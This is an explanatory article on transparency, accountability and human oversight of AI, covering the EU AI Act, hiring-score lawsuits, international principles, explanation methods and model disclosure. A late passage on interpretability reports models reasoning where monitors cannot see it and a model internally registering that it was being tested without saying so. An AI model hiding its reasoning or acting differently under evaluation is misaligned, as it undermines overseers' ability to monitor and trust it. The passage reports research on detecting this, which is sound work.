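# Transparency, accountability and human oversight of AI: from agreed principles to practice

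## What the three requirements ask, and of whom

Governments, international organisations and scientific panels want artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the people who build and use them, to meet three requirements: transparency, accountability and human oversight. These matter most where a system's output affects people who had no say in its use. For example, employers use AI to sort job applications, lenders use it to decide who gets credit, and public authorities use models to plan for epidemics.

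*Transparency* means making information about an AI system available to a specified recipient in a form that recipient can use. The definition includes the recipient because people differ in what they can use. An auditor can work with source code, for example, but a rejected job applicant usually cannot. De Laat (2017) argued in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* that anyone who calls for transparency has to specify what should be disclosed and to whom. *Explainability* is narrower and means the degree to which someone can give the reasons for a system's output in terms a person understands. A company can be open about its data and error rates and still be unable to explain an individual result.

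*Accountability* is a relation between an actor and a forum, as the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can question the actor, judge the conduct and impose consequences. A forum may be a court, a regulator, a parliament or an affected individual, and the consequences range from bad publicity to a fine or a forced resignation.

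*Human oversight* is the monitoring of an AI system by people who can understand, correct, override or stop it. An overseer is a person whom an organisation assigns to this work. The European Union's AI Act sets out what overseers need for "high-risk" systems, which are those used for purposes that the Act lists as needing special safeguards, such as hiring and credit scoring. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* also requires these systems to be designed to help overseers stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should cast doubt on it.

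### How the requirements depend on one another

An employer might ask a recruiter to check an AI system's rankings of job applicants. If she sees only a score of 2 out of 5, she can either accept it or guess whether it is wrong. To disagree for a reason, she needs to know what information went into the score, how often such scores are wrong, and for which applicants they are least reliable. Under EU law, as set out in the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, the instructions that come with a high-risk system must state its expected accuracy, any known circumstances that may affect that accuracy, and the oversight measures.

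A forum needs that information too, and it also needs somebody to question. If a company publishes a long technical report on its system but nobody there has to answer questions about it, readers may learn a good deal and still be unable to hold anyone to account. For this reason Bovens treats open government as a prerequisite of accountability, not as accountability in itself. Records help the people being questioned give informed answers. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its *AI principles* in 2019. Under these principles, those who develop and run AI should keep its datasets, processes and decisions traceable so that they can analyse an output later and respond to inquiries.

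Oversight and accountability also depend on each other. An official who had no power to overrule a system can tell a court what happened, but she can hardly justify a decision she couldn't change. An overseer whose approvals nobody examines has little reason to review each case carefully instead of just clicking to approve it.

### Two cases: a score and a forecast

The first case is a score that ranks job applicants. On 20 January 2026 two applicants sued Eightfold AI, whose software large employers use to assess candidates. Their central allegation, according to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026), is that Eightfold secretly produced dossiers on applicants and "likelihood of success" scores from 0 to 5. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also say they had no chance to correct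 errors, and it names Microsoft, Chevron and Bayer among the company's customers.

The plaintiffs base their argument on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US federal law that gives people rights over the reports that others compile about them. Fortune (2026) compared their claim to the duty of credit rating agencies to tell people why their score fell. Eightfold disputes the allegations. According to Particle.news, the company says it does not scrape social media and relies on data that candidates share or customers provide. By the end of April, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), from the law firm Akin Gump, listed the suit in the federal court for Northern California.

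The second case is invented. A team at a national health institute forecasts how many hospital beds patients with a respiratory infection will fill four weeks from now. The team's central estimate is 9,000 beds, with a 90% chance that the true figure will fall between 6,000 and 14,000. The country can free 10,000 beds without cancelling other care. The health minister has to decide this week whether to postpone planned operations. Postponing them would leave patients waiting in pain needlessly if the wave turns out small, but going ahead would mean hospitals turn sick people away if it turns out large.

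An applicant with a low score can point out that the system has recorded the wrong degree or missed two years of work, and someone can check. She can seldom show that she would have done the job well, because the employer never saw her do it. The forecast, by contrast, contains no entry about any particular patient, so a man whose hip operation the minister postpones cannot ask the institute to correct his record. He might dispute an assumption about how fast the infection spreads, or the minister's view of how much risk the country should run. How much risk to run is a political judgement that no forecast can settle, and the natural place to argue about it is parliament, where ministers answer for their decisions.

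Timing also differs, because in four weeks everyone will know how many beds were full. Even then, if the minister also restricted public gatherings and admissions stayed low, it may be unclear whether the forecast was too high or the restrictions worked.

### Who can see what, and who can change it

Several people have a role between the building of a model and its effect on someone's life. A *modeller* is a person or team that builds, tests or runs a model, which may be statistical, AI-based or mechanistic (its equations describe a process such as the spread of an infection). The *decision-maker* is the official or manager who acts on the output and has authority over the decision. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines two more roles under EU law. The *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The *deployer*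 uses the system under its own authority. One body may fill several of these roles, as the health institute does when it both builds and issues its forecast. The table applies the roles to the two cases, using the EU terms loosely where EU law would not apply.

| Role | In the two cases | Can usually see | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modeller | Engineers at the software company; the forecasting team | Training data, assumptions, test results | The model and how it presents uncertainty |
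| Provider | The software company; the health institute | Test results and reports of problems from users | The product, its instructions, its availability |
| Deployer | The employer; the health ministry | How its own staff use the system, and the logs it holds | Whether to use the system, who checks it, how much time they get |
| Decision-maker | The hiring manager; the minister | The output and whatever others pass on with it | The decision |
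| Overseer | A recruiter who checks scores; an official who compares forecasts with hospital returns | Individual outputs, warnings, the file | One output at a time, or whether the system keeps running |
| Affected person | The applicant; patients | Often only the outcome | Errors in personal data, if someone discloses the data |
| Forum | A court or regulator; parliament | What it can compel others to hand over | The consequences for the actor |

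The engineers who know most about the model never meet the applicant, and the recruiter who has the applicant's file cannot alter the model. EU law tries to close this gap by requiring providers and deployers to inform each other. Besides the provider's instructions, the European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to keep the system's logs for at least six months, and to tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents. Deployers must also inform people when a listed high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. A duty of that kind would do little for the man with the postponed operation, because a forecast of national bed numbers is not about any particular person.

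Spreading the work over so many people makes it harder to say who should answer for a bad result. De Laat traces this concern to Helen Nissenbaum, who warned in the 1990s that responsibility becomes diluted as computer systems pass through "many hands". The courts now face a version of this problem. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), the software company Workday must defend itself against claims that its product screened out job applicants at other companies. The applicants want Workday to answer for the tool it made, although the other companies did the hiring.

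Over-reliance raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The provider can put a warning about automation bias on the screen, but the employer decides how quickly a recruiter must review files. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act divides responsibility for the problem unevenly between the two, and that its focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

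### Written rules and learned models

The way people now build such systems can leave even the modeller, who knows the system best, unable to say why it gave a particular applicant a 2.

A written rule states criteria that someone has chosen. An employer might reject everyone without a driving licence, or add up points for experience and qualifications. Review sites similarly rank restaurants by a weighted sum of customers' ratings. People can read the weights, though they may object to them, and anyone with the ratings can redo the sum.

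A learned model is built differently. The modeller collects past cases whose outcomes are known, such as former applicants and records of how well they did once hired. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit those outcomes well, and the modeller checks the result on cases held back from training. Nobody writes down the criteria, and the procedure finds whatever patterns in the data help to predict the outcome, whether or not they have anything to do with merit. De Laat contrasts a diner's rating of a restaurant's food, which is a judgement of the food itself, with a history of credit card use, which only serves to predict whether someone will repay a loan.

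Some learned models remain readable. A decision tree repeatedly splits past cases by whichever attribute best separates good outcomes from bad, and a person can trace an applicant's path through the branches to her result. To gain accuracy, modellers often train hundreds of trees on slightly different samples and take the majority result, so no single path explains the outcome. Neural networks, the kind of model behind today's chatbots, are harder still to interpret. They pass the input through layers of weighted connections, and a modeller can print out every weight but cannot tell from the list how much an applicant's employment gap counted against her.

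The modeller of an unreadable system can still report where the data came from, how often the model erred in testing, and what counted as "success" in the records that trained it. People choose that definition of success, and their choice is often contestable, since a model that predicts which recruits will stay for two years will rank people differently from one that predicts sales. Researchers can also estimate afterwards how much each input contributed to an output. Another option is to build only models that people can read, which de Laat favours even if they are somewhat less accurate.

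### Endorsement, adoption and effect

A claim that an organisation "has" human oversight can mean three things. The organisation may have *endorsed* the requirement, which takes only a declaration. It may have *adopted* a procedure, such as a review step, a notice to applicants or a route of appeal. Or the procedure may have had its intended *effect*, for example if reviewers catch wrongful rejections that would otherwise have gone through.

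Each of these needs its own evidence, and people easily offer evidence of one as proof of another. The OECD reports that by May 2023 governments in over 70 jurisdictions had registered more than 1,000 policy initiatives that follow its principles. That is good evidence of activity, but it doesn't show whether any rejected applicant got an explanation she could use.

Even a binding law may change very little at first. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring apply only from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that an amending regulation of July 2026 postponed them. Until then, an employer can put off appointing the competent overseer the Act requires.

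Where organisations do prepare, the procedure may exist mainly on paper. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that point to an organisational chart when they have to document human oversight, and assume that is enough. A chart shows who reports to whom, but not whether oversight works. To find that out, the employer would have to count how many wrong scores the reviewers correct and how many sound ones they make worse. In the hospital case, the ministry could ask whether the minister knew, when she decided, that the range went up to 14,000 beds.

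The *principle-practice gap* is the difference between what an organisation or state endorses and what its AI systems and procedures do. It can arise because nobody turned the principle into a procedure, or because the procedure does not work. An employer with no review step can start by creating one. But if an employer's reviewers already approve every score they see, it has to find out why, and hiring more reviewers may not help.

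## What governments and scientific bodies have agreed

Five international texts cover most of what governments have agreed on transparency, accountability and human oversight of AI. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published ethics guidelines in April 2019, and the OECD adopted its principles the following month. In 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, and the World Health Organization (WHO) issued guidance on AI for health. In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted a treaty, the Framework Convention on AI. Only the treaty can create legal duties, and it is not yet in force.

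### The wording side by side

| Text | Transparency | Accountability | Human oversight | Addressed to | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group, 2019 | Traceable data and decisions; explanations suited to the listener; notice that a system is AI | Audits, reporting of harm, redress | A person intervenes in each decision, monitors the system, or decides whether to use it | Developers, deployers, users | None |
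| OECD, 2019 and 2024 | Notice of AI use; plain information on the factors behind an output; information for challenging it | AI actors answer for proper functioning, according to their role | Capacity for human agency and oversight; means to override, repair or retire a system | Those who build, run or use AI; governments | None |
| UNESCO, 2021 | Notice when AI informs a decision; explanation on request | A person or existing legal entity is always responsible | Oversight by individuals and by the public | Member states | None |
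| WHO, 2021 | Documentation before design or use that clinicians, patients and regulators can follow | Those who use AI in care answer for using it under the right conditions | People stay in control of medical decisions | Health ministries, developers, care providers | None |
| Council of Europe, 2024 | "Adequate" requirements suited to context and risk | Measures to ensure accountability for harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | "Oversight" in general, with no express duty of human oversight | States | Binding on states that ratify, once in force |

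Under UNESCO's Recommendation, an applicant who wanted to know why she scored 2 out of 5 could ask for an explanation. The OECD principles would give her plain information about the factors behind the score "where feasible and useful", along with information that lets her challenge it. The commentary in the OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* rules out a general duty to disclose source code or datasets, which may be trade secrets and may be too complex to help anyone understand an outcome. Instead, the company might tell her the main factors in the decision, or why a seemingly similar applicant got a different score. The OECD also accepts that some systems might become less accurate if modellers had to make them explainable by cutting the variables to a number that people can follow.

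The explanatory report that the Council of Europe published with its AI convention emphasizes record-keeping. It lists the origin of the data, the training methods and the efforts to reduce risk among the things worth documenting, so that people can contest a result and someone can be held accountable for it. The report also acknowledges that even a system's designers often cannot trace exactly how it reached an outcome, which makes transparency a matter of degree.

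The texts differ on what people should be accountable for. The OECD wants AI actors to answer for the "proper functioning" of their systems and for respecting its other principles, while the convention refers to "adverse impacts". Suppose scoring software marks down career breaks, as its makers intended, and a woman loses a job because of it. Under the convention's wording, she could start from the effect on her rights, but under the OECD's she would have to argue that the makers had breached another principle, such as fairness.

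Neither the OECD principle nor the convention names a forum. The OECD does not specify who may make the inquiries that traceable records are meant to help answer, and the convention leaves states to choose among courts, liability rules and administrative procedures. The OECD principle therefore describes only half of accountability as Bovens defined it. UNESCO's wording at least means that a company cannot blame the software, because it must always be able to point to a responsible person or legal entity.

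The texts differ most on human oversight. The EU expert group described the three arrangements in the table and added that human intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable. WHO's guidance comes close to requiring such intervention for medical treatment. UNESCO's version includes oversight by the public, so a parliamentary inquiry into the hospital forecast would count, as would the official's check of the forecast against hospital returns. The OECD's 2019 text referred to a "capacity for human determination". In 2024, governments replaced this with "human agency and oversight" and added that such safeguards should also address misuse.

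The OECD qualifies all three requirements with phrases such as "appropriate to the context" and "consistent with the state of the art", so the same document can cover both film recommendations and cancer diagnoses. This wording also lets an employer decide that glancing at each score is appropriate oversight, and nothing in the principles would clearly prove the employer wrong.

### A treaty without a right to human review

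The treaty is the only one of the five texts with legal force, and its early drafts were the firmest on human oversight. In *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?*, the international lawyer Amoroso (2025) traces how the wording weakened. In December 2021 the committee preparing the treaty wanted, as a minimum for the public sector, a mandatory right to human review of decisions that an AI system takes or informs. The first draft, of June 2022, contained a right to human review and, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a human instead of a machine. The right to review was gone by July 2023, and the option of dealing with a human was gone by December. The Council of Europe's December draft still offered "human agency and oversight" as one possible wording for the preamble, but the final preamble leaves it out.

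The drafting group met in private, so outsiders cannot check why it removed human review. Amoroso cites reports that the United States, which took part without being a member of the Council of Europe, opposed any binding language on human involvement. Critics saw the concession as part of a bargain to win signatures from the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, all of which have since signed. In April 2024 the Council's own Parliamentary Assembly voted unanimously to ask for human review to be restored.

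A general duty of "oversight" remains, which the explanatory report describes mainly in terms of institutions: regulators, audits, certification and ethics committees. The report does give human review, before or after a decision, as an example of the safeguards that states should provide when AI affects human rights. But it also states that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, and Amoroso reads its "should" as expressing a preference.

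Amoroso nonetheless argues that states must ensure human oversight because human rights law already obliges them to take active steps to protect people's rights. A legal article, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, similarly treats the convention's principles as tools for developing human rights standards. If courts accept such arguments, the treaty could require more than its negotiators were willing to write down.

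The treaty's coverage of companies also varies by state. The treaty applies to public authorities and companies acting for them, but each state chooses whether to apply its principles to other companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen to apply the principles and Ukraine to take other measures, while the EU will rely on its AI Act, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl. A private employer that scores applicants would therefore come under the principles in Norway but not necessarily in Ukraine. The treaty doesn't cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

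In October 2026 the database listed 21 signatories and a single ratification, by the EU in May. The treaty needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards those three.

### Shared words, different meanings

Researchers had noticed years earlier that people could agree on the words for AI principles but on little else. In 2019 three researchers at ETH Zurich collected 84 documents that set out ethical principles for AI, nearly nine in ten of them published after 2016. Companies had written 19 and government agencies 18. The researchers tagged every relevant passage and grouped the tags into eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, more than any other principle. Justice and fairness, avoiding harm,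 responsibility, and privacy each appeared in more than half, but no principle appeared in all 84. Human oversight was not one of the eleven principles, though the researchers mention it as one of several means of achieving transparency.

The 73 documents differed widely in what they meant by transparency. Some authors wanted organisations to disclose source code. Others wanted them to disclose how they used data, what a system could not do, who was responsible for it, or how much money had gone into it. Most justified transparency as a way to reduce harm and improve AI, but some wanted to satisfy the law or win trust, and a few linked it to democracy. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Of the 84 documents, 24 were addressed to the issuer's own people, such as its employees or members,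 and 13 specified no audience.

A company could therefore endorse transparency by releasing a tool that explains outputs, a regulator could endorse it by demanding to audit that company, and both would count towards the 73.

The sample was also narrower than "global agreement" suggests. The researchers read documents in five European languages, more than a third of the documents came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and African and South American countries were represented only through international bodies. Two of the three researchers later extended the count to 116 documents in a study for the Council of Europe (2020). They still found no principle common to all the documents, and they found "sharp" disagreement over what to do in practice. Other reviewers ranked the principles differently. *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* compares several such reviews and finds that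 justice and fairness is the only principle they all treat as core. The reviews differ partly because they used different documents and methods, so transparency's first place in 2019 may partly reflect how the researchers counted.

### What the scientific panels report

Two international scientific bodies have recently looked at the evidence on whether any of this works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio, Stephen Clare, Carina Prunkl and colleagues, covers general-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots, and its risks. The other body, which has a wider remit, is a 40-member panel that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. It published its first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), in July 2026.

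The panel borrows a central idea from the Safety Report, the "evidence dilemma". Governments must either act now on weak evidence or wait for better evidence and perhaps act too late. Bengio led the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

In its chapter on governance, the United Nations panel counts over 40 types of instrument, from binding laws to voluntary codes. It finds that they are fragmented, concentrated in companies, and rarely measure real-world effectiveness. Some include no means of measurement, and others measure only inputs, such as how many recruiters an employer has trained to check scores. The panel also says that nobody has yet turned human oversight into "a measurable requirement". In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the panel aimed to "make human control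 a technical reality", according to Arab News' *UN panel aims for ‘human control’ of AI* (2026). Five months later, the panel reported that reliable methods of keeping control over highly autonomous systems were still underdeveloped.

The panel also wants evaluators to test the whole deployed system, including its users and surroundings, not just the model. For example, a vendor's accuracy figures for a hiring tool do not measure how well it works when a recruiter has two minutes to review each file.

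In its list of evidence gaps, the panel concludes that evidence of the instruments' real-world effectiveness "remains thin". The panel means that studies are missing, so some review steps and disclosure rules may work well. It plans a separate brief on governance instruments and how to evaluate them.

Its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, so it does not recommend a particular law. But it calls transparency and accountability "key pillars for meaningful access to justice", and reports that too little of either now makes it harder for people to get a remedy when an AI-assisted decision violates their rights.

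### Objections to the panel

In February 2026, the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 members of a scientific panel on the impact of AI. The United States, which had asked for the recorded vote, and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

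According to the United Nations' meeting summary, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), the US representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the organisation to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Ukraine explained that it supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian expert, whom it linked to a state-owned bank.

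The American objection is about who should assess AI and whether the UN should try to regulate it. As reported, it does not cover whether a rejected applicant deserves an explanation. The United States belongs to the OECD, whose members have adopted its AI principles, and it signed the Council of Europe treaty in 2024. But it has been consistently wary of international bodies with a say over AI, which limits how far agreed wording can become common rules.

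Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), who favour international assessment, complain in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report leaves unclear how the panel secures and demonstrates its independence. Governments had argued about this while designing the panel. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted governments to be able to give the panel some guidance and to play a larger part in nominations. The same article contrasts the panel's annual reports with those of the UN's climate panel, which take six or seven years and allow extensive review of drafts. The AI panel published its first findings less than five months after its members took office. Because AI changes so quickly, reports may need to come at that pace, but this leaves outside experts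 less time to find mistakes.

### Three reasons, three versions

People who support the requirements give different reasons for them, and the reasons lead to different rules.

One is respect for the person affected. The Council of Europe's explanatory report on the treaty says AI should not weaken people's ability to make their own choices or "reduce them to mere data points". On this view, the applicant should get reasons and a hearing even if her score is correct, much as a guilty defendant should still get a trial. The explanation is mainly for her, and oversight should give her someone who listens and can change the result. The dropped right to deal with a human makes most sense as a way to show this respect. But hearing every applicant is expensive when 10,000 people apply, and a ten-second review by a recruiter is hardly more respectful than a decision by software.

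Another reason is democratic legitimacy, which means that people should have some influence over decisions officials make on their behalf, and officials should answer to them for those decisions. This reason fits the hospital forecast better than the job score. The institute would publish its assumptions, and parliament would ask the minister why she accepted a given risk of running out of beds. The man whose operation she postponed would not need a personal explanation of the model. The argument applies less easily to a private employer, which nobody elected, though it is stronger if a few companies come to screen applicants for much of the labour market. The United Nations panel has a similar concern on a larger scale, that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries could undermine democratic accountability.

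The third reason is that people can correct a system's errors. Amoroso defends human oversight largely for this reason. People make mistakes too, but in different ways from machines, which Amoroso says detect statistical patterns without understanding what they mean. The claim about understanding is contestable, but the argument doesn't need it, because a reviewer helps if she catches the system's mistakes and leaves its correct results alone.

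Improving an AI system's decisions by overruling it is harder than it sounds. Suppose a system sorts 100 applicants into "suitable" and "unsuitable" and gets 10 wrong. A recruiter working alone would get 20 wrong, and her mistakes are unrelated to the system's. If she overrules it whenever she disagrees, she will on average correct 8 of its 10 errors but spoil 18 of its 90 correct results. The total number of errors doubles from 10 to 20, even though she and the system make different mistakes. To improve on the system, she has to know when her own judgement is better, which requires knowing where the system tends to go wrong.

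Someone who cares only about errors would give information on error rates to whoever can act on it, and would keep the recruiter only if she improved the results. Better testing, or a second model that checks the first, might reduce errors without her. Someone who cares about respect might keep her even if the results were somewhat less accurate, because applicants should be able to make their case to a person. The two would also disagree about whether to use an unreadable model that made slightly fewer mistakes than a readable one. Yet both could sign a text that calls for "appropriate" human oversight, and so could a member of parliament who mainly wanted ministers to answer questions.

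## What transparency requires

Transparency depends on what an organisation discloses and to whom, and also on when people receive the information and what they can do with it. If the health institute gives the minister its full range of 6,000 to 14,000 beds before she decides about planned operations, she can weigh the risk of running out. If she sees the range only in an annual report, she can't use it for that decision, but members of parliament could still ask why nobody showed it to her in time.

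De Laat distinguishes three stages that an organisation can disclose information about: collecting data, building a model from them, and using the model to make decisions. De Laat argues that disclosure about one stage means little without the others, because flaws in the data carry over into the model. A company could explain exactly how its model scored an applicant and still leave out that the training records came from managers who marked women down.

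### Five kinds of information about one score

The applicant who scored 2 out of 5, the employer who bought the software and the court that may hear her complaint each need different information.

| Kind of information | Main recipient | Stage | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that AI is in use | The applicant | Before she applies, or with the decision | Ask questions, look for errors, complain |
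| Documentation of the system | The employer | Before buying it | Refuse it, or limit what recruiters use it for |
| Explanation of her score | The applicant and the recruiter | Before the rejection is final | Correct the record, or overrule the score |
| Logs of what happened | A court or investigator | After a dispute begins | Reconstruct the decision and find out who made it |
| Access for testers | Auditors and researchers | Before release and during use | Look for errors and bias across many applicants |

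Notice is the easiest of these to give, and an applicant who doesn't know that software scored her has no reason to ask for anything else. The plaintiffs in the Eightfold case say they didn't know that software had scored them.

A useful log records the inputs, the model version, the output and what the recruiter then did. The version matters because providers update their models. If the company cannot tell which version scored the applicant in January, nobody can rerun the score in June to check it.

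Testers can find out whether a system treats a group of people unfairly, which no explanation of a single score can show. *Transparency in Generative AI Systems* (Smith and Luka, 2026) describes the launch of the Apple Card in 2019, when customers noticed that spouses who shared their finances had very different credit limits. Many concluded that the system discriminated against women. A couple could not tell whether it did by comparing their two limits. New York's financial regulator, which could examine the lender's records, reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination.

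Testers without inside access can still submit pairs of applications that differ in one detail and compare the scores. De Laat notes that this kind of testing takes a lot of work and yields limited information about the model.

### Documents about data, models and systems

A *model card* is a short document about a trained model, in a format that researchers at Google proposed in 2019. The model's developers state what it is for and which uses it does not suit. They also choose groups of people for whom it might perform differently, test it on each group separately, and publish the results with the model's known limitations. Separate results can reveal differences between groups that an average hides. If a hiring model is right about 90% of applicants with unbroken careers and 70% of those with gaps, and one applicant in ten has a gap, its overall accuracy is 88%. An employer who saw only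 the overall figure would not know to have a recruiter check the applicants with gaps.

Dataset documentation covers an earlier stage. It records why the data was collected, where it came from, who labelled it, which groups are rare or missing, and which uses would be inappropriate. De Laat describes the sort of problem it could reveal. The people who labelled past applicants "fit" or "unfit" may have been prejudiced, or the data may come from a different setting, as when insurers bought prescription records from pharmacies to predict health risks. Deleting sex or race from the data does not solve the problem, because other variables may correlate with them, and deleting those too would discard information that helps the model predict.

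A *system card* describes the whole product built around one or more models, including its instructions, filters, interface and human checks. Smith and Luka point out that the same model can power very different systems. An employer might, for example, automatically reject everyone who scores below 3. That rule affects applicants as much as the model does, but it would not appear on the model card, because the employer chose it after the modeller had finished. AI companies also use the term "system card" for the long safety reports they publish with new chatbots.

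Public registers list the algorithms that public bodies use. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened theirs in 2020. For each system, an official enters its purpose, the data it uses, how people check its output and whom to contact. A journalist can then learn, without asking, that a city uses software to check benefit claims. But registers depend on officials to enter their systems, so when a system is missing, a reader cannot tell whether the city doesn't use it or hasn't listed it.

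### Explaining a single score

None of these documents would explain why one applicant got a 2. Modellers often use *attribution* methods to explain an individual output by dividing it among the inputs. One widely used family relies on Shapley values, named after Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out a way to divide a group's earnings among its members.

Suppose the applicant's file shows a two-year gap in employment and no degree, and both count against her. The modeller chooses a comparison, here an otherwise identical applicant with a degree and no gap, and runs the model on all four combinations of degree and employment gap.

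| Degree on record | Two-year gap | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 3.5 |
| Yes | Yes | 3.0 |
| No | No | 3.1 |
| No | Yes | 2.0 |

She scored 1.5 points less than the comparison, and the modeller wants to know how much of that comes from each entry. Adding the gap first lowers the score from 3.5 to 3.0, a loss of 0.5. Adding it after the missing degree lowers the score from 3.1 to 2.0, a loss of 1.1. The gap's Shapley value is the average of these two losses, 0.8 points. The losses for the missing degree are 0.4 and 1.0, which average 0.7, and the two Shapley values add up to the full 1.5. With 30 inputs there are over a billion combinations, so software usually estimates the averages from a sample.

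Another approach is to make many small changes to the applicant's inputs, record the score each time, and fit a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights approximate how the model scores people like her, even if it scores other applicants quite differently.

### Where explanations go wrong

An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what actually produced the output. It can be clear and sensible without being faithful.

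Even a correct attribution can mislead someone who uses it for the wrong purpose. Correcting the missing degree would raise the applicant's score to 3.0, as the table shows, but she might expect only 2.7 because the attribution assigns 0.7 points to the degree. If the employer interviews everyone with a score of 3 or more, she might wrongly conclude that the correction wouldn't get her an interview.

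The result also depends on what she is compared with. If the modeller had compared her with an applicant who also had no degree on record, the gap would account for the whole difference of 1.1 points. Both attributions are correct answers to different questions, and a company could choose whichever one causes it less trouble.

Other problems make an explanation wrong about the model itself. Software that estimates attributions often fills in values from other people's records, which can create impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with 20 years of experience. The model was not trained on such cases, so its output for them is a poor guide to how it treats real people. A weighted sum can also miss an interaction that mattered. In the example, the gap counts against an applicant more than twice as much when the degree is missing, and no single weight for the gap can capture that.

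Chatbots add a further difficulty because the explanations they give, however fluent, may not describe the computation behind their answers. For example, an employer might ask a chatbot to score a CV, and it might give a gap in employment as a reason for the score. A tester can check this by removing the gap and running the CV again. If the score stays the same, the explanation was probably unfaithful, unless another detail in the CV carries the same information.

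### What researchers can read inside a model

*Interpretability* research tries to find out what happens inside a model, instead of inferring it from inputs and outputs. By December 2026, two leading teams had turned away from the goal of explaining models completely. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of neural networks, by breaking them down into components that people can interpret. Over the past year, it has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar, earlier change by Google DeepMind's team.

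One of Lindsey's reasons is that developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but newer models can do more of the work without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Researchers are trying to translate a model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a language model together. One copy turns a list of internal numbers into a description, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must have kept. Before releasing Claude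 Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the method to find cases where the model's internal activity reflected that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. But the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers check their findings with other methods.

According to Lindsey, Anthropic already builds monitors on tools of this kind, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They are also made for developers investigating their own models. A rejected applicant would need the developer to run them for her, and somebody would still have to verify the resulting description. For hiring and credit, this strengthens de Laat's case for using models that people can read from the start.

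### How much the large developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures what companies publish about *foundation models*, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. It scores 13 companies against 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers compiled reports from public sources, with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each item independently and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores.

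The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each.

The comparison with 2024 is weak because the indicators changed. Only 9 of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the rest were altered. Some also became stricter. Companies used to earn a point for a description as vague as "text generation", but in 2025 they had to list the capabilities they specifically trained for. A company that published exactly the same information in both years could therefore have lost points. Four of the 13 companies were also new to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave them scores of 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them, the average would have been about 49.

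Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, released no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and that Google was significantly late with its documentation for Gemini 2.5.

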